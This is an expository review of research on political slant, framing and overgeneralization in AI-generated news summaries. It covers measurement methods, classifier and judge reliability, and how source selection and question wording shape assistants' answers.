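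In one study, three models summarized 60 articles in which people had already marked the morally charged words. Each summary could be up to 200 words long. The models were first given a plain request, then instructions to preserve the moral framing. With the plain request, Llama-3-70B kept about 6 of the marked words per article. When the researchers gave it the list of marked words and asked it to keep them, it kept about 10. The word limit was the same, so lack of space does not fully explain why the model dropped so many marked words after the plain request.

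When summaries drop quotations, much of the moral language goes with them. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations each, while Llama's plain summaries averaged 1.2. Quotations with a morally charged word fell more sharply, from 2.3 to 0.4. In the Calder Bay story, a summary of this kind would say that the mayor supports the cap and the landlords oppose it. It would leave out both "keep families in their homes" and "stop building dead", so neither side would gain an obvious advantage.

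Eight media and communication experts compared the summaries and explained their ratings. Of their comments on the plain summaries, 58 percent were about lost moral framing and 3 percent were about moral framing that the model had added to a neutral passage. When the model had to list the moral words itself and then preserve them, 21 percent of the comments were about losses and 23 percent were about additions. Each percentage seems to rest on fewer than 50 comments, so the figures are uncertain. They still suggest that plain summaries mostly remove moral language, and that asking a model to preserve it can lead the model to add some.

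### Framing with no party attached

Pastorino and Moosavi asked more broadly whether a summary steers the reader toward any interpretation at all. They analysed 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles and compared them with summaries written by people. Their label "framed" covers loaded wording, selective emphasis and statements about who or what is to blame, regardless of political direction. The model's sentence about South Africa's "growing scandal" over meat is framed in this sense, though it helps no party.

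Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the votes, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Among the summaries that the models had called framed, the experts agreed about 77.8 percent. Among those that the models had called not framed, the experts considered 16.3 percent framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two shares as weights to correct the totals:

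framing rate = (0.778 × number labelled framed + 0.163 × number labelled not framed) / total number

If the models label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is (0.778 × 60 + 0.163 × 40) / 100, or about 53 percent. The formula always gives a rate between 16.3 and 77.8 percent, so it makes differences between systems look smaller than they do in the raw votes.

The human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, exceeded the human rate for politics, and many exceeded it for health and science. Small models often fell below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

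Within a family of related models, the larger versions tended to produce slightly less framing. Training on this collection of BBC summaries had a larger effect, lowering the framing rate by an estimated 8 to 19 percentage points. If training can reduce the extra framing, it is probably a matter of style and not an unavoidable result of shortening a text.

A high framing rate is not necessarily a sign of distortion. More than half of the BBC's own political summaries counted as framed, and a summary that correctly reports whom an inquiry blamed for an accident could count too. The BBC's strict impartiality rules also make its writers a demanding baseline, and the models' framing rate might have looked low compared with that of a tabloid's headlines.

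Length may have made the models look worse. The framed texts averaged 147 words and the others 83, and a longer text has more room for a phrase that steers the reader. The correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), so length accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation across all the texts. Length could still matter more when comparing people, who wrote a single sentence, with models that wrote more.

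Although Pastorino and Moosavi revised their paper in May 2026, the summaries in it come from two collections published in 2024, and the systems go back as far as GPT-2. The results show that fluent models of that period often framed the news more than BBC writers did, but not how often current products do so.

### Scientific findings stated too broadly

The clearest evidence of a regular shift without a party comes from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

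- **From some people to people in general:** an abstract reported how disinformation had affected the participants' beliefs about climate change, and ChatGPT's summary extended the effect to "individuals' beliefs".
- **From past to present:** an operation on leg veins "was safe" in a trial, but DeepSeek's summary said that it "is a safe and effective treatment option".
- **From a finding to advice:** a study supported the use of the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude's summary said that the diet "should be considered".

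A summary can make several of these changes at once. One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

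Peters and Chin-Yee also counted the opposite change, where a summary narrowed a broad claim. The table gives the counts for newer models given a simple request to summarize 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Summaries that broadened the claim | Summaries that narrowed it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | +69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | +45 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
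| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | +20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | +11 |

The study's best-known result is that three of these models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Those figures measure the net change, and the upper one comes from a different prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but a sign test on the counts in the table gives a p-value of about 0.013 for Claude 3.5 and less than 0.0001 for Claude 3.7. Claude was the most cautious of the recent models, but it still broadened claims more often than it narrowed them.

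Most of the models did worse when the prompt told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. DeepSeek's net change rose from 26 to 67 and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60. Only Claude 3.5 improved, from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this.

Doctors and other specialists had already summarized the full medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for medical readers, so the models' summaries could also be compared with human ones. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human summary. If 30 percent of the human summaries had one, for example, the odds would be 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give a rate of about 68 percent for the models, which is a little more than twice as high, not almost five times.

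None of these texts was a news article, and specialists who write for doctors are probably more careful than a newspaper's health desk. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, news summaries contain similar mistakes. In the hand-read sample of browser summaries, Xia and colleagues could not confirm 144 sentences from the original articles, and 37 of those overstated or overinterpreted what the articles said. One article reported that officials seemed to have chosen books for removal by searching for keywords. The summary added that they had done this "rather than" judging the books on academic merit, which the article had only implied.

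One possible reason models overgeneralize is that they treat general claims as stronger than people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions. Some were plain generalizations, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such statements more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. Rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, so the study does not establish why models overgeneralize, but it suggests that dropping a qualifier changes how ordinary readers understand a claim more than it does for the scientists who wrote it.

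### How a summary can lose an opinion and gain an interpretation

Models make political texts more neutral, and they also frame the news more than BBC writers do. These findings are compatible because ideology and framing are different properties of a text, so one summary can have less ideological slant and more framing.

Suppose a tenants' magazine reports the Calder Bay vote like this: "After three years of landlords squeezing families, the council has finally said no." A model might summarize it as "In a dramatic test of local power, Calder Bay's divided council has capped yearly rent increases at 3 percent." The summary drops "squeezing" and "finally", which made the original sympathetic to tenants, and adds "dramatic test of local power", an interpretation that the magazine never offered and that helps neither side. A judge of ideology would correctly label the magazine left-leaning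 and the summary centrist, and a judge of framing would correctly label both as framed.

A short summary is prone to this kind of addition because it must quickly convey what a story is about, while a long article can leave the point implicit and let the details build up. Xia and colleagues examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries in all three browsers did. The usual cause was that the summary stated a conclusion without the article's hedges or surrounding detail. One article had 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans cheques from savings in government spending, with calculations and quotations from both sides. Its summaries opened by stating that the payments were "almost certainly not going to happen". Another article gave a nuanced account of a Democratic primary, but its summaries described the contest with words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict".

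The added interpretation sometimes matches the outlet's politics. Among articles that GPT-5.2 had labelled neutral, 9 percent of those from right-leaning outlets received a right-leaning summary and 1 percent received a left-leaning one. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6 percent received a left-leaning summary and almost none received a right-leaning one. The models may have responded to the outlet's name or reputation, or the articles may have had a slight lean that became more visible when condensed. In either case, the added lean does not always favour the same party.

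### When a neutral habit helps one side

Even if a model treats every article alike, its summaries can favour one side in a particular dispute. In Calder Bay, a model that tends to broaden findings might turn the council's cautious study into a plain statement that rent caps reduce construction, which would help the landlords. If the council had commissioned a tentative study showing that caps prevent evictions, the same tendency would have helped the tenants. Over many stories, it helps whichever side relies more on cautious research, because that side's claims contain more qualifiers that a summary can drop.

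An experiment could distinguish a general habit of dropping caveats from a political preference. A researcher could write pairs of reports on equally tentative studies, one convenient for the left and one for the right, and count how often a model's summaries drop the caveats from each. If the habit is general, the two rates would be the same. Peters and Chin-Yee did not sort their texts by political implication, so their counts can't be used to test this. Zhou and Tan came closer to such a test, though of emphasis rather than caveats, when they swapped Trump's and Biden's names. They found unequal treatment, which is evidence against the strictest form of this view.

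Pulling a summary toward the centre has a similar effect when one side's claims are better supported than the other's. Gemini's refusal to say whether Lucy Letby was guilty sounded balanced, but it gave doubts about the court's verdict the same weight as the verdict itself. Moderate wording suits a dispute over values, such as how to weigh tenants' security against landlords' freedom to set rents. But when one side has the facts wrong, moderate wording helps that side, which may be the left in one story and the right in another.

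## Whether the measured slant comes from the measuring method

Some of the disagreement over direction may come from how researchers measure slant. The Polarization Index of Vijay and colleagues showed a lean toward the Democrats, while Kennedy and colleagues reported a pull toward the centre. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, however, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found that the summaries had too little centrist content and, in most models, too much from the right. The three studies tested different models, but they also used different baselines and different tools for labelling the text. If a baseline or a tool can produce a lean by itself, the reported slant may not be in the summaries.

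### Thirteen models and balanced sets of articles

Huang and colleagues studied summaries that combine several articles. They took articles from a public archive of American news and used dates and shared vocabulary to group those about the same event. They gave each article its publisher's political rating from AllSides, a website that rates news outlets. They kept only events with at least one article each from the left, the centre and the right, for a total of 181 events and 742 articles.

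The study tested 13 open models from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. To look for a lean, it gave the models sets with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, then used a classifier to measure how much of each summary leaned each way. A model without a lean should produce about a third of each. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model in each family.

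| Model (billions of parameters) | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1) | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Llama 3 (1) | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Across all 13 models, the centrist share ranged from 4 to 22 percent and the right-leaning share from 38 to 66 percent. Huang and colleagues describe the three smallest Qwen models as left-leaning because 44 to 54 percent of their output leaned left. In the largest of those three, however, the right-leaning share was 48 percent, higher than the left-leaning share. The order of the articles probably doesn't explain these results, because changing which side's article came first made no significant difference in 195 tests on the study's fairness measures.

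### Two definitions of a fair share

The study has two main measures of political balance, and zero is the best score on both. Equal Fairness is the gap between the side with the most space in the summary and the side with the least:

gap = largest share − smallest share

Ratio Fairness compares the summary's shares with those of the articles. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 10 percent of the text from left to centre adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving it from left to right adds 0.2 because that is two steps.

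Suppose a model combines six articles on the Calder Bay vote, four from left-leaning outlets, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. A summary with two sentences from each group has a gap of zero, so it passes on Equal Fairness. But getting from the articles' shares to the summary's means moving one sixth of the text from left to centre and another sixth from left to right, which counts double. The distance is 1/6 + 2/6 = 0.5, so the summary fails on Ratio Fairness. A summary with four left-leaning sentences, one centrist and one right-leaning has a distance of zero but a gap of 4/6 − 1/6 = 0.5. No summary of these six articles can score zero on both measures.

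Neither definition is obviously right. In the researchers' collection, events with six or more articles had a surplus of articles from left-leaning outlets, and a summary that matched those shares would reproduce the surplus. A summary with equal shares would give one outlet as much space as four others together. The two definitions agree only when the articles are balanced, so the balanced sets are the more useful test.

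### One summary against four baselines

The choice of baseline can change whether a summary is judged slanted, and in which direction, even when everyone agrees on the labels. Suppose a tenants' magazine reports the Calder Bay vote with five arguments for the rent cap and one against. A model's summary of the article reads: "Calder Bay has capped yearly rent increases at 3 percent. Rents had risen 22 percent in three years, and the mayor says the cap will keep families in their homes. Landlords say it will stop new building." The rise in rents and the mayor's claim are arguments for the cap, and the landlords' claim is an argument against it. This two-to-one split favors the cap if the baseline is an equal number of arguments on each side, but it is slanted against the cap if the baseline is the article's five-to-one split.

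| Baseline | Arguments for and against the cap | Verdict on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The magazine article | 5 to 1 | Leans toward the landlords |
| An editor's summary of the article | 2 to 1 | No slant |
| The magazine, the Courier and a landlords' newsletter together | 8 to 8 | Leans toward the tenants |
| An ideal of neutral wording | Not counted | No slant, since no word is loaded |

The source article is the best baseline for identifying what the model changed, and Xia and colleagues used it for the browsers. But a faithful summary of a one-sided article passes this test even though it gives readers a one-sided account. Shortening also makes it difficult to match the source exactly. With room for only three arguments, the model could not have kept a ratio of 5 to 1, and leaving out the landlords altogether would have been just as far from that ratio in the other direction.

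A human summary is a fairer comparison in that respect, because the editor had the same space to fill. But editors have leanings too, and a model that copied those leanings perfectly would appear to have no slant. Huang and colleagues had no human summaries of the events they studied.

Comparing a summary with a balanced set of articles suits an assistant that merges several pages, because it tests whether the reader hears from every side. Here, the model is marked down for omitting arguments from two publications it was not given. The comparison also treats equal space for each side as correct, which is doubtful when the facts favour one of them.

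A check for neutral wording can catch editorializing but not omitted context, so the summary would still have passed if the model had cut the sentence about the landlords.

In a worked example from *When Bigger Isn't Better*, two of these standards conflict. The articles were about Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, who had objected when a judge sent Trump's former campaign chairman to jail. The summary replaced an angry quotation from Giuliani with a plain statement that he had criticized the decision. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38 percent in the articles to 44 percent in the summary, which is better by the standard of neutral wording. But 56 percent of the summary counted as right-leaning, when the balanced share would have been a third.

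The right-leaning part reported that Giuliani had suggested pardons, criticized the judge and spoken out against the investigation. Another of the study's measures classed the same statements as negative toward Giuliani. A summary may therefore have a large right-leaning share because it reports what people on the right have said, not because it favours them.

### Labels for outlets and classifiers for articles

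An outlet's rating is a rough guide to any single article. In the sample that Xia and colleagues used, 66 percent of the articles came from left-leaning or right-leaning outlets, but GPT-5.2 found an ideological lean in only 39 percent. A set with one article each from a left, center and right outlet could consist of three neutral reports. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that outlet ratings may add some noise. They also merged AllSides' "lean left" with "left" and "lean right" with "right", so a mildly left-leaning outlet could balance a strongly right-leaning one.

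If many of the articles were neutral, an accurate classifier should have found plenty of neutral text in the summaries. The centrist share was 4 to 22 percent, so either the models made the news more partisan or the classifier missed neutral sentences.

There are good reasons to suspect the classifier. It was bucketresearch's *PoliticalBiasBERT*, a free program built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Its download page mentions a forthcoming paper and cites *We Can Detect Your Bias*, in which Baly and colleagues tested a classifier of the same type. That classifier labelled 80 percent of articles correctly when its training had included other articles from the same outlets. When the outlets were new to it, it labelled only 37 percent correctly, less than the 42 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

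The classifier had mostly learned to recognize outlets. When the researchers trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published an article, it was right 80 percent of the time, even though they had removed explicit clues such as the outlet's name. A language model's summary doesn't have the house style of any of those outlets, so 37 percent is probably the better estimate of such a classifier's accuracy on summaries. Baly and colleagues raised that figure to 51 percent with a training method designed to keep the classifier from learning to recognize outlets. The description of PoliticalBiasBERT doesn't mention such a method.

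Short texts are even harder to classify. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) tested existing classifiers, one of which appears to be PoliticalBiasBERT, on 12 collections of texts. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a classifier finds most of the texts that belong under a label and rarely applies that label to others. With three equally common labels, random guessing scores about 33. That classifier scored 57 on full-length articles from the collection it had trained on, 29 on news texts averaging 66 words, and 22 on statements averaging 11 words. GPT-4 wrote the statements, so they are not news, but they are closer in length to the single sentences that Equal Fairness depends on.

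A better classifier would only partly solve this problem. The best one Volf and Simko built, trained on examples from ten collections, correctly labelled 89 percent of the full-length articles but only 58 percent of the 66-word news texts.

Researchers also mean different things by "centre". In the collection used to train PoliticalBiasBERT, it means a centrist ideology. In the prompts for *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how models and people classify news, it means either no significant bias or a balance of left and right. A sentence like "The council voted 7 to 4" is "centre" only by the second definition, because it shows no bias but expresses no ideology either.

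Labelling errors could make two tools produce opposite findings about the same summaries. Suppose 100 sentences lean left, 100 are centrist and 100 lean right. The first tool correctly labels only 15 of the centrist sentences and mislabels 5 from each side as centrist. It counts 25 centrist sentences, or 8 percent of the total, which looks like the shortage that Huang and colleagues found. The second tool correctly labels 90 of the centrist sentences but mislabels 50 from each side as centrist. It counts 190, or 63 percent, which looks like center-collapse.

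These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones on news summaries. Huang and colleagues could have run their classifier on the source articles as well. If it had found as little centrist content in articles from centrist outlets as it did in the summaries, the shortage in the summaries would have been a classifier error.

The classifier's errors probably don't explain all of the measured slant. The same classifier labelled all 13 models' summaries, yet the right-leaning share was 66 percent for the largest Gemma model and 39 percent for the smallest Qwen model. The summaries must have differed in some way, if only in style. Part of the shortage of centrist sentences may also be real. A model that merges three reports may organize the summary around what supporters and critics say and use the centrist report only for background. Many readers would consider that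 fair, but very few of the summary's sentences would count as centrist.

### Judges that react to the source

Many newer studies use a model judge instead of a trained classifier, and a judge's ratings can change with the information it is given about the author. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, which included naming no author and describing the author as a person from France, China or the United States.

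Average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of writer and judge when no author was named. It fell when the judges read that the author was "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" to 0 percent when the author was described as "a person from China". DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

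Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) instead interprets it as a reaction to whether a statement fits its supposed author. DeepSeek's ratings on the war in Gaza fit the second interpretation better, because it gave slightly higher agreement ratings to those statements when they were attributed to a Chinese author. On either interpretation, the same text received different scores depending on the author it was attributed to.

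Agreeing with a statement is a different task from labelling its politics, so these numbers don't transfer directly to news summaries. A judge that sees the name of a conservative outlet may label the text conservative because of the name. Xia and colleagues included the article's web domain in their prompt for checking accuracy. They found nearly equal accuracy across outlets, which suggests that the name did little harm, although a biased judge could also have hidden a real difference.

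*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges changed their scores when a label presented a text as their own work or another model's, and that the direction of the change depended on the criterion. Omitting the label is an obvious precaution, but the paper leaves open whether this reliably removes the bias.

### The case for the existing measurements

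Researchers can check model judges against people, as the browser study did. Two annotators labelled 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and their agreement on ideology was good, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge, GPT-5.2, matched one annotator's labels 92 percent of the time on attitudes toward Democrats and 82 percent of the time on attitudes toward Republicans. Because GPT-5.2 labelled both the articles and the summaries, a constant lean in its labels would largely cancel out when the two are compared. This design is much stronger than comparing outlet ratings for the articles with a classifier's labels for the summaries.

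The check is less reassuring for small shifts in ideology. GPT-5.2 matched the annotator's ideology label 80 percent of the time, but its F1 score, averaged over the five points of the scale, was only 0.47. This usually means that a judge does well on the most common label, here probably "neutral", and poorly on the rarer ones. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points. A summary that softens a left-leaning article into a neutral one also shifts the rating by one point, so the judge's typical error is as large as the effect it has to detect.

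A second defence of a measured slant is that different methods agree, but agreement between model judges is weak evidence because they may share the same faults. In the labelling test by Kennedy and colleagues, the commercial models other than DeepSeek largely agreed with one another but agreed poorly with the reference labels. The highest kappa with those labels was only 0.221, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either the models made similar mistakes or the reference labels were poor.

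Agreement between studies is more convincing when their methods have different weaknesses. The finding that summaries tone down strong language has this kind of support, since it appears both in GPT-5.2's labels and in the study by Liscio and colleagues, where people had marked the moral words. The studies do not agree on which party summaries favor. Vijay and colleagues' classifiers and the browser study's labels for party attitudes point toward the Democrats, while the classifiers used by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues mostly point right.

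### A test that could settle the question

A better test would use fixed articles from both sides, human raters who don't know the source, and a recorded direction for every error. Xia and colleagues had fixed articles, and the public broadcasters had human raters, but no study seems to have combined all three. The test could work like this:

1. Choose articles in matched pairs, such as reports on similar accusations against a Democrat and a Republican, with similar length and evidence. Have readers judge each article's lean from the text instead of relying on the outlet's rating.
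2. Ask each assistant for several default summaries of every article, and have journalists write summaries of the same length.
3. Remove the names of outlets, writers and models. Show each summary beside its article to equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters.
4. Have the raters list every wrong fact, misleading omission and loaded word, and record whether it helps the left, the right or neither.
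5. Count an error as favouring a side only if most left-leaning and most right-leaning raters agree on which side it helps. Publish the disputed cases separately.

A left-leaning article contains more left-leaning arguments, so even random cuts would remove more of them, which could look like a deliberate move toward the centre. Interpreting the counts therefore requires comparing the models' summaries with journalists' summaries of the same article. The main views predict different patterns in the errors that models make beyond those of the journalists.

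| View | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles |
|---|---|---|
| The errors have no direction | Extra errors help both sides equally | Extra errors help both sides equally |
| The summaries favour the Democrats | Extra errors mostly help the left | Extra errors mostly help the left |
| The summaries moderate both sides | Extra errors mostly help the right | Extra errors mostly help the left |

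Researchers could also run the existing classifiers and model judges on the same summaries. If a tool's scores showed a lean that the raters could not find, the lean would probably come from the tool.

A sign test would need about 200 independent errors that favour a side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 60 to 40 split, and about 800 to have the same chance of detecting a 55 to 45 split. If one summary in five contained such an error, the raters would have to read about 1,000 summaries to detect the larger split and 4,000 to detect the smaller one.

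Human raters react to sources as well. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cites a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with an aphorism when they believed a politician from their own party had said it. Hiding the outlet's name should reduce this effect, but regular readers may recognize a publication by its style, as BERT did. The researchers could ask each rater to guess the outlet, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings from the rest.

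## Whether the slant comes from the sources chosen and the question asked

Many experiments on slant gave the models fixed articles to summarize. An assistant that searches the web chooses its own sources, so its answer can be slanted because those sources were one-sided or because it distorted balanced ones. An auditor who rates only the finished answer can't tell which happened.

Suppose that half of the arguments in everything published about Calder Bay's rent cap favour the cap. A search returns pages in which 75 percent of the arguments favour it, and in the assistant's answer the share is 70 percent. The answer is 20 points more favourable to the cap than the coverage as a whole:

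total lean = (pages found − all coverage) + (answer − pages found)

20 = (75 − 50) + (70 − 75) = 25 − 5

The search moved the answer 25 points toward the tenants, and the writing moved it 5 points back. Training the model to write more neutrally would not fix the lean, because it came from the search.

### Answers that are faithful to the wrong page

Most of the factual errors that Suzgun and colleagues recorded began with the search. They sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 percent of cases the search had found nothing adequate, and in 32.7 percent it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. The model misread the right page in only 3.3 percent and dropped or misapplied an important qualifier, such as "proposed", in 1.5 percent.

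One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7 percent. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the study by two of its researchers, one model found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12 percent. The model answered 10, which matched its source but was wrong for the question.

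These percentages can't be applied directly to slant. The questions were about details such as dates, figures and names, so the answers could not show whether an assistant had dropped one side's argument. The sorting of errors by cause was also uncertain, since all three model judges agreed on only 54.5 percent of them.

Choosing reputable outlets doesn't always prevent distortion. In June 2025, a false story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace, but Britain's Telegraph and Australia's News.com.au were among the outlets that carried the claim. NewsGuard, which gives both outlets good reliability ratings, says such coverage filled the search results and chatbots then treated the story as fact.

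### What decides which pages an assistant reads

A publisher can ask AI companies' software to stay away by listing it in a file on its website called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. The BBC uses such a file and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its content. In the February 2026 test, all the questions came from BBC stories, but Grok 4 cited the BBC in only 28.5 percent of its answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6.9 percent, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that these differences reflect both how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions and how well its search works.

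Claude still answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly, so an assistant can usually get the facts in a blocked outlet's stories from other publishers, though it may not get the outlet's choice of emphasis. If the Courier blocked an assistant and the landlords' newsletter did not, the assistant could still report the 7 to 4 vote correctly, but from an account written for landlords.

Licensing deals may have a similar effect. In *AI’s got news for you*, written for the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) studied how AI tools source the news. The Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper that licenses its work to AI companies, appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers, according to *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed*. The BBC appeared in none. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5 percent of news queries and Perplexity used it for 36 percent, according to IPPR's *ChatGPT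 draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*. The comparison in that title is less striking than it sounds, because a single citation would put any outlet ahead of the BBC in ChatGPT.

A faithful summary of mostly Guardian reporting could lean left even if the model had no political preference. The Guardian's licensing deal with OpenAI might explain its prominence in ChatGPT, but it would not explain why the paper was also Gemini's most common source, appearing in 53 percent of answers.

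A few outlets have a large influence. In *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, Tobitt (2026) reports that on average 34 percent of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand. Perplexity cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's software. In the Tow Center's earlier test, published by Columbia Journalism Review, several chatbots also seemed to get around such blocks, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of articles instead of the originals.

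Paywalls seem to affect which outlet gets credit more than whether AI assistants can report a story. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. The assistants covered the content of 64 percent of the paywalled articles and 70 percent of the free ones. For paywalled articles, they usually found the same story on a free site, but sometimes they cited the paywalled page itself and reproduced long passages. They linked to a Canadian news site in 52 percent of their answers but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28 percent. Readers who don't follow the links therefore often can't tell whose account the answer is based on.

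Lawsuits may also affect which sources a model uses. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions in the 2025 audit, and 58 percent of them were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests that the Canadian media's copyright case against OpenAI may explain this, but says the effect of the case is not known.

### How the cited outlets lean

The largest count of citations comes from a website where people compare the answers of two AI search systems. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 links that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave between March and May 2025. About 9 percent led to news outlets. Yang rated each outlet's politics by the American Twitter users who shared its links, from −1 (mainly registered Democrats) to 1 (mainly registered Republicans). Outlets below −0.33 were classed as left-leaning and those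 above 0.33 as right-leaning.

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| The 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

Almost all the other citations went to outlets rated centrist. Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35 percent of the OpenAI models' news citations. Even so, all three companies' models cited left-leaning outlets at least 19 times as often as right-leaning ones, which Yang describes as a pronounced liberal bias.

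The rating method weakens that conclusion because it measures who shares an outlet's links in the United States, not what the outlet publishes. It rates Spain's El País, France's Le Monde, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC as left-leaning, and The Guardian as centrist. Republicans may share fewer links to foreign news. A Russian-speaking user whose answer cites RBC has therefore not necessarily received a left-wing account.

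The study also has no baseline for what the models could have cited. Most of the questions weren't about politics, and the published figures don't show how many right-leaning outlets had covered each subject. Yang argues that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems because it changed little with the type of question. But earlier studies that Yang reviews found a similar lean in ordinary search engines. In one, Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news search. The AI tool's sources leaned slightly less to the left than Google's, but they were of lower quality, and the quality gap was widest for queries about right-wing parties.

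Google's models cited left-leaning outlets more often than OpenAI's, but in Forum AI's 2026 test, ChatGPT's neutrality failures were much more one-sided than Gemini's. If the choice of outlets explained most of the slant in answers, the pattern should be the reverse. These figures come from two studies that used different questions and were a year apart, so they are only weak evidence that something other than the outlets' politics was at work. State-controlled outlets, which appeared in 15 percent of the answers in Forum AI's test, are a problem that a left-right measure doesn't capture.

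### The wording of the question

Users can influence the sources without meaning to by how they word a question. Asking how "rent controls" will hurt Calder Bay is likely to bring up different pages than asking how "tenant protections" will help it. Yang cites research which found that ordinary search engines returned results with different leanings when political queries were worded differently.

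A question can also contain a mistake. To test this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real news from the United States and Canada. A BBC article had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked instead for the figure from the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the plan. An assistant that answered "53 percent" would be attributing a progressive group's estimate to Heritage.

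Each of four models answered 100 such questions. On ordinary questions they had been right 88 to 96 percent of the time.

| | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Grok often recovered the right facts without detecting the false premise in the question, while Claude often detected it but still chose a wrong answer. GPT-5 scored barely above the 17 percent expected from guessing among six options. Suzgun and colleagues think the models treat the user's version of events as true and then search for material that fits it. If so, a false premise affects both the search and the writing. The questions were all in English and deliberately misleading, so ordinary users would probably see fewer failures.

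These errors favour whichever side the premise favours. To measure this, researchers need pairs of questions with opposite premises, like Forum AI's two prompts on voter ID laws. An assistant that takes the same side both times may have its own preference or may be relying on one-sided sources. But Forum AI's pair was about opinions, and one pair is far too few to establish how assistants handle news.

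False stories are a harder test, because the web may contain many pages that repeat them and few that correct them. For its yearly audit, NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about false news claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of responses containing false information rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Perplexity's rate was 47 percent in 2025. Gemini's rose from 7 to 17 percent, and Claude's didn't change.

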